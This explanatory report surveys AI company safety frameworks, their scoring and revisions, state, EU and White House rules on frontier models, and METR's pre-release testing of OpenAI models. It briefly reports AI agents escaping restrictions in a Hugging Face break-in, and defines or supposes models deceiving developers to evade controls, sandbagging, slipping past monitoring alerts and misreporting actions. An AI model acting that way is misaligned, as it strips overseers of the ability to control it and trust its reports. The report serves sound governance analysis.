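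Some of the wording has since become more exact. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives details of the threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, which a model reaches if it could replace a world-leading specialist. According to the footnotes, a team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The baseline for comparison is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. An outside biologist could use these details to argue that Anthropic had misjudged a model, though deciding whether a model can replace a specialist would still take judgement.

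Companies have been more willing to set numerical thresholds for AI research. One of Anthropic's tests is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI measures speed, and rates a model Critical if it makes possible a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. These thresholds are easier to dispute because a critic can ask for the cost or the number of weeks.

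OpenAI's framework also requires numerical thresholds that it does not state. The company sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a dangerous level. For every safeguard, it also chooses a way to measure how well the safeguard works and "an efficacy threshold" that the safeguard has to reach, which is close to being a release condition. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases and some information about the safeguards, but it does not promise to publish the thresholds.

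Companies have done no better at keeping their promise to explain how they chose their thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds, and Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving details.

### Who decides, and what outsiders can expect

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with some oversight of the company. The board and the trust have to explicitly approve the decision only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument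 that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

The two companies make quite different commitments to outside evaluators. OpenAI promises to have third parties test a model's dangerous abilities only if it decides that the release "warrants deeper testing", and only "when available and feasible". Similar conditions apply to outside tests of its safeguards. Its advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion. The section on outside participation sets no minimum testing time and does not list what OpenAI will tell the testers.

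Anthropic makes more detailed promises, but they concern people who review its risk reports, not those who test a model before release. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It will remove only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and it expects to spend some time answering their questions. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

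These are good terms, but Anthropic has to offer them only in certain circumstances. A full review is required when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much of it that outsiders could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and may release a model between reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not require an outsider to see that analysis first.

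### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) is the most detailed comparison of all twelve frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, took their standards from industries with decades of experience managing serious risks, such as aviation and nuclear power. They turned these into 65 criteria, weighted by importance, and scored every framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion.

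The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company finds risks, decides how much risk is too much, reduces risk, and divides responsibility. One or two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These are the results for the five companies in the earlier table:

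| | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

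The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every point. It would score 51%, almost three times the median. Companies have the most room to copy one another on governance. Only Anthropic had anything like a dedicated executive for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Analysing risk is a harder problem, and even the imaginary company scores only 28% on it. This group of criteria includes defining risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, on which every company scored below 25%. A full statement of tolerance would give both a harm and a probability, such as no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not say what probability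 of such harm is too high. Readers therefore cannot work out from its framework what "sufficiently minimize" requires.

The companies scored lowest on looking for dangers not yet identified, where none exceeded 10%. Stelling and colleagues also objected to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which companies often attach to their most important actions, including pausing development. They concluded that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

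Anthropic's score of 34% measures how well its written framework meets a deliberately aspirational standard, not how safe the company is. Aviation met such a standard only after decades of learning from accidents. The researchers ignored system cards and actual behaviour, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one that promised a lot. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card.

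The scores also measure whether a promise exists, not how good it is. A company gets credit for defining a threshold even if it sets the threshold far too high. The choice of criteria can also change the ranking. This study puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published enough of their reasoning for readers to check G42's marks.

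The findings about missing probabilities and vague wording are more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can confirm them by reading the documents. The ranking is also out of date for Anthropic, since the study scored version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework, published that December, a "living document". The framework rated each danger as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and OpenAI could release a model if its rating with safeguards in place was Medium or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the two lower levels, saying they had played no part in how it ran the process. It also replaced the release rule with a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

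In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi accepted that almost every new model would be at least Medium anyway, but he defended the lower levels as a scale that helped people think about how far a model had come. That is a fair point, particularly for outsiders, who now learn that a model is below High but not how far below.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements. The removal of persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, drew the most attention, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) put it in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society, and said it would address the problem through its usage rules and investigations. Zvi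 found this unconvincing because OpenAI could do its own part while society did the rest. The company did at least list and explain the change, as it had promised in Seoul.

The new version handled the testing of fine-tuned models differently. Steven Adler complained that OpenAI had left this change out of its list of revisions, so readers had to compare the two versions to find it. The new text mentions fine-tuning a model during tests as something to do "if the weights will be released". A footnote adds that versions made from a model below the High level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think their abilities have increased significantly.

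The new rule may be sensible, since fully testing dozens of small variants of a weak model would waste effort. OpenAI also published the rule. But further training can bring out abilities that the original model did not show. Readers who relied on the list of changes would not have known there was a change to debate. The Seoul promise to explain revisions was meant to prevent this.

OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It set three conditions: the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. These conditions do limit the exception, but the Seoul commitments contain no such exception. A company whose safeguards are only slightly stronger than a reckless competitor's could still be taking an intolerable risk.

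The 2025 framework contained no safeguard standards for Critical models, and OpenAI promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified some. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI was still working on another revision on 18 August 2026, eleven days after its announcement about Astra.

OpenAI said the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework was part of a wider tightening and not only a response to the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

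OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under its tighter security controls. Whether it kept its promise to halt depends on whether those controls count as the missing standard. The framework does not specify what form the standard must take or whether OpenAI has to publish it, so an outsider cannot tell whether the controls qualify.

### Anthropic's risk reports and roadmaps

Anthropic built the first versions of its policy from "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level, before it could go ahead. The company defined the early levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

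Anthropic also made several smaller changes. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who set out to steal a model. It first activated that level's safeguards the same month. Each change may have been reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the first requirement just after missing it and the second when it was about to have to meet it. Readers could see this because the company logged the changes.

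The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits only to the former. In place of many of the old requirements, it publishes regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals on which it grades its own progress.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests had not shown clearly whether models had passed its thresholds, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could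 have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Anthropic's policy also argues that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument has some force, but any developer can use it to justify continuing, and it is most tempting to the companies with the most to gain. Anthropic limits the argument in one case. If it has or will soon have a model above its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

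In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. Both views can be right. If Anthropic was never going to stop alone, people were better off knowing that, but its original promise had been valuable mainly because it did not depend on what others did.

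In Seoul, Anthropic agreed not to deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold, and this commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic now writes that it "cannot commit" to its industry-wide standards unilaterally. It could reply that the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by "other relevant risk factors", among other things, and that the risk from competitors is one of them. On that reading, though, a company could meet the commitment while the total danger kept rising.

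Under the old policy, outsiders could ask whether Anthropic had the required safeguards in place. Now they have to assess the company's argument in each risk report about whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. That takes more expertise and information, so the quality of outside review matters more.

Progress on the roadmap is easier to follow. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Launching a project is a modest achievement, so the more detailed goals are a better test of the system. Anthropic has also published marked-up comparisons with each small revision since the rewrite, so readers don't have to hunt for changes the way Adler had to with OpenAI's framework.

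Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on how the company takes advice from external experts and approves changes to the document. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

The best-known accusation that a company broke its Seoul promises concerns when Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and within days opened it to free users of its Gemini app, still without publishing a card. In early April, Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model left its experimental stage.

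Google published a first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with little about safety tests. A fuller version followed on 28 April. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* reported that Google had found the model materially better at tasks involved in cyberattacks, and had written that "it has passed our early warning alert threshold". The alert means that a model may soon reach one of Google's capability thresholds, not that it has reached one. The public had been using the model for almost five weeks before Google disclosed the result.

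On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They objected to the delay and to Google's failure to say which outsiders had tested the model and whether the UK AI Security Institute was among them. They asked Google to set a timetable for publishing future safety reports.

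Google told *Time* magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the institute and other third parties had checked its models, Gemini 2.5 among them. It named Apollo Research and two security companies, Dreadnode and Vaultis, as outside testers. It also said that it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 only after releasing it on 25 March. Someone told only that the institute had checked the model would probably have assumed this happened before the release.

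The accusation about the delay is weaker than it first appears, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for public reports. Google agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, which it said it had done, and to report the model's abilities and limitations publicly. Calling the model experimental is still a poor excuse, because the commitments do not exempt experimental models and the risk to the public depends on who can use a model, whatever its label.

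The parliamentarians had a stronger case about outside testers. Google had promised to explain how external actors took part in assessing its models, but its April documents mentioned external testers without naming them. Google named them only after the parliamentarians and a journalist asked.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. On launch day, 18 November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report comparing the model with Google's capability thresholds. It also said that it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access. Gemini 3 Pro was officially a preview too, so Google could evidently publish a card for a model it did not yet consider finished.

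## What laws and the White House accord require

The Seoul commitments set no deadline for safety reports, but California now requires large developers to publish a safety report on a new model by the day they release it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice that helps companies comply with its AI Act. In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

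These rules require developers to publish much of what they used to publish voluntarily. None of them sets a level of danger at which a company must not release a model.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

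Such a developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its review of safeguards before a release and its use of third parties to assess risks. The law does not specify where a threshold should lie or require the company to state a number. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk would probably be precise enough, as would a statement that the company consults outsiders when it thinks this useful.

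The law is more specific about which dangers count. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. These thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which may be one reason the company wrote a separate document for its legal duties.

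On or before release day, the developer must also publish a report on the model, which can be a system card. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A single sentence might satisfy that last requirement. The developer does not have to name the evaluators or disclose what it refused to show them, how long they had or which version they tested. For example, such a report could have described SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra simply as outside testing for biological risks.

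The law does not count giving a model to evaluators as deployment, so a developer can do this without triggering the duty to publish. That exception would be hard to apply to a release like Gemini 2.5 Pro's, because free users of a consumer app do not use it primarily to evaluate the model. A model that never reaches customers needs no report, so OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra without publishing its test results.

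California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on the incidents, with identifying details removed.

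Most kinds of critical safety incident defined in the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face would therefore depend on whether its agents had deceived the company as well as escaping its restrictions.

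Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. Disclosing redactions is better than omitting material silently, but the company initially decides what counts as a trade secret.

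A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Steven Adler's complaint that OpenAI didn't list a change on fine-tuned models would be stronger under this rule. But a company could still change its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. A developer commits a violation if, for example, it fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, and their employer may not use a contract to stop them. This protection covers only employees, so an outside evaluator bound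 by a non-disclosure agreement would need some other protection.

### An alleged breach and a lawsuit

Little more than a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it, Fortune reported in February 2026. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging the company's work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

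OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to a model with both High hacking ability and the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and its own experts had not found the second ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI may well have intended the extra condition all along. But a reader of the framework could reasonably have expected the safeguards, and learned of the condition only when the company explained itself. A law that punishes broken promises gives companies more reason to word them loosely. A legislature could reduce that incentive by requiring measurable conditions, but California has not done so.

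California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that contained something close to a legal release condition. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text much closer to California's law.

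When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, her office said that large AI developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and issue yearly reports. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

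Under the dropped ban, a court could have decided whether a risk was "unreasonable," not only whether a company had kept its own promises. That standard is vague too, but a judge would have interpreted it, and a company could not have met it simply by writing a weaker framework. Developers could fairly have complained that they could not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable.

Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind.

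The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats much of California's text. Section 10(a)(5) uses the same wording about third parties, so a developer must describe its approach to using them but does not have to give them anything in particular. The report due on release day has the same contents, except that Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable. Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

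Section 10(d) is new. It requires a large developer to hire a third party once a year to audit whether the developer has complied with the section's requirements, which include following its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models.

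The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act. An outside evaluator hired to test a model before release has no such right. The company can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and can restrict copying or note-taking. These limits seem reasonable for trade secrets, though a ban on notes would make a complicated safety case much harder to check.

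The auditor then writes a report on the company's compliance, any material deviations and its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state may also request the report, but the Act allows the company to redact that version too, so the auditor could see evidence that the Attorney General does not.

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its model is safe. If a framework requires two days of biology tests, the auditor can check that the company spent two days on them, but section 10(d) does not require the auditor to decide whether two days were enough. The audit also does not have to happen before a release. However, the auditor can find out whether the company followed its promised procedure when a launch was running late, which an evaluator with access only to the model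 cannot do.

SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many duties, including the framework and the audit, begin in 2028. The duty to publish a report on release day has no later date, so it presumably starts in 2027. From 1 January 2027, a large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file with the state to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement covers the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and none of the listed items concerns the safety of its models.

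As in California, the Attorney General enforces most of the Illinois law. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and barred private lawsuits. That version also made failing to have an audit a separate violation.

### California's voluntary audits

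California now has auditing laws as well, but the audits are voluntary. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, presented it as the first framework in the nation for independent assessments of AI safety risks (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

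Legislators weakened SB 813 shortly before it passed. On 24 August they removed a proposed state commission and provisions for the state to develop minimum safety standards. They also made clear that a company does not need an audit to develop or release an AI system. In a letter welcoming these changes, BSA, a software industry group, argued that companies can show responsibility with their own impact assessments and risk management programmes, without the concerns that third-party audits raise.

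A company's own assessment lacks the independence that makes an audit worth having, though it costs less and exposes fewer secrets. Developers with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer for an audit. The registry may be more useful than the voluntary audits, because Illinois and the White House accord will both create demand for auditors, and few organisations have the necessary expertise.

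### The European code

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter is for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, so a company that refuses to sign must show compliance in other ways. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

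The Code has stricter requirements for thresholds than the American laws. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do. They must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The company still chooses the levels, but a regulator can object that a level such as "meaningful uplift" is not measurable.

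A signatory normally has to give the EU's AI Office a detailed Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report includes the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the safety margins it allowed and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It also explains how the company made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. This comes closer to a full account of a release condition than anything the American laws require, but it goes to a regulator. The public gets summaries of the framework and the Model Report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

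The Code is also the only one of these instruments that deals directly with what evaluators receive before a release. A footnote in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Code's requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Under the Code, evaluation teams should have appropriate access to the model, information about it and time to work. This can include access to the model's internal workings, details of its training data and the results of earlier tests.

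Much depends on the word "appropriate", which researchers have since tried to define. What is appropriate varies with the risk and the type of test, since an evaluator checking whether a model refuses simple requests needs less than one looking for sandbagging. But the developer first decides what is appropriate. A company that offers four days could argue that this was appropriate for the tests the evaluator had planned, even if the short deadline was the reason the evaluator planned so few.

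Two exemptions allow a signatory to use no external evaluators. The first applies when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the Code's process. This avoids pointless work on minor updates, but the developer has to judge the model's safety before any outsider has tested it. The second applies when the developer has searched early and still cannot find qualified evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that relies on either exemption has to justify this in its Model Report, so the AI Office would know about it, although the public might not.

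The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which have both published safety frameworks, did not sign. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legal duties.

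Each company promised four layers of oversight, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. First, internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, the company engages an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

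The external assessment therefore concerns the company's controls. It could cover more than a test of one model before release, including the research and internal use that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But the wording does not specify whether the outsider is an auditor who checks procedures or an evaluator who tries to defeat them. An auditor might confirm that a monitoring system was switched on and that staff answered its alerts, while an evaluator might discover that a model could avoid triggering those alerts.

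The companies did not promise to publish the findings or to give the outsider any particular access or time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Six auditors could therefore approve six sets of controls by six different standards. The signatories do plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observed that the auditors have no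 deadline for finishing their work.

The description of the auditor's job also changed slightly. In a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". That sounds broader than checking that controls work, but what it means will depend on the contracts. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if it gave the auditor almost nothing to read.

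In May 2026, before the accord, the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release (CGTN, 2026). Officials had renegotiated agreements that dated from Joe Biden's presidency.

### Bills before Congress

The accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers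 to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### The rules side by side

The table leaves out California's voluntary auditing laws and the proposals in Congress.

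| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | Framework; report by release day | Broadly as in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit report | Summaries of framework and Model Report, where necessary | Roadmap for safety controls |
| What goes only to a government | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Full framework and Model Report | Nothing specified |
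| What the developer may redact | Trade secrets and security or safety details, with an explanation | Broadly as in California | As in California, including from the state's copy of the audit | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | Not addressed |
| What outsiders must receive | Nothing specified | No yearly audit | Auditor: all reasonably necessary materials. Pre-release testers: nothing specified | "Appropriate" access, information and time, with two exemptions | Nothing specified |
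| Who enforces it | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million in an earlier version | AI Office, under the AI Act; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Nobody |
| When it applies | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | First deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

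### One model on its release day

Suppose that a Californian company, Heron Labs, releases a model called Kite on 1 March 2028, and that none of these rules has changed. Heron has $2 billion in yearly revenue, has signed both the EU Code and the accord, and sells Kite in Europe and all three states.

Heron has a private rule that a model may misreport no more than 1% of its actions. The first two versions of Kite fail, at 1.4% and 1.2%, and the third passes at 0.9%. Heron gives the second version to an outside evaluator for four days. The evaluator finds that Kite can guide a novice through most of the steps for making a known biological weapon. Heron then adds a classifier to block such conversations, tests it internally and launches the third version.

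On release day, a citizen can read the framework on Heron's website, which promises to release models only when safeguards have "sufficiently reduced" severe risks. Kite's system card summarises the biology results, describes the classifier with some details redacted for public safety, and notes that an outside organisation tested an early version of Kite. It does not disclose that the organisation never tried the classifier. The card may also omit the honesty tests, since misreporting is not in itself a catastrophic risk under the state laws. The citizen would then not know about the 1% rule or the two versions that failed it.

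The evaluator knows what it found in the second version, but unless Heron tells it, it may not know that a third version exists or how well the classifier works. The Code entitles the evaluator to appropriate information, but Heron could argue that testing the model's abilities didn't require details of a later safeguard. If the evaluator's contract resembles the ones OpenAI has published, the evaluator also needs Heron's permission to describe a version that never went on sale. It might realise from the system card that the public could misunderstand its role, but be unable to correct the misunderstanding.

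Regulators in California and Illinois have received summaries, perhaps two months old, of the risks of using Heron's models internally. Otherwise, they can read only what the public can. The AI Office in Brussels has the Model Report, which includes Heron's reasons for accepting the remaining biological risk and any available report from the evaluator. European officials could therefore know more about a Californian model than Californian officials do. None of these regulators had to approve the launch.

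Later in 2028, the Illinois auditor examines Heron's records and can see the unredacted description of the classifier. If Heron skipped a step that its framework required, the auditor should report it, and a redacted account will be public within 30 days of Heron receiving the report. California could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, less than Heron earns in five hours. A European fine could reach $60 million if the same failure also broke the AI Act.

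The auditor may have nothing to report about the honesty rule, because Heron kept the 1% limit out of its framework. Heron could therefore have raised the limit to 1.5% and released the first version without breaking its published promises. If the framework had included the limit, releasing that version would have violated California law, and the auditor in Illinois would have had a number to check.

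## What METR was told before OpenAI's releases

METR has tested OpenAI's models before release since 2023, mostly with no legal right to receive anything in particular. OpenAI decided what to share, and this changed from one model to the next. METR mainly wanted to know whether a model could act on its own well enough, or speed up AI research enough, for people to lose control of it, and that question stayed roughly the same across models.

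A test can miss an ability, so an evaluator that wants to call a model safe needs an upper bound, a level of ability the model almost certainly does not exceed. METR has often been unable to give one.

### From GPT-4 to o3

In early 2023, METR's team was still part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4, but not the one it later released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The team also could not fine-tune the model. OpenAI acknowledged that judging the released model reliably would require testers to test the final version and fine-tune it. The team could not tell whether the released GPT-4 shared the weaknesses it found in the early versions. METR later wrote that nobody should consider this work an audit, partly because METR had no right to disclose its findings outside OpenAI.

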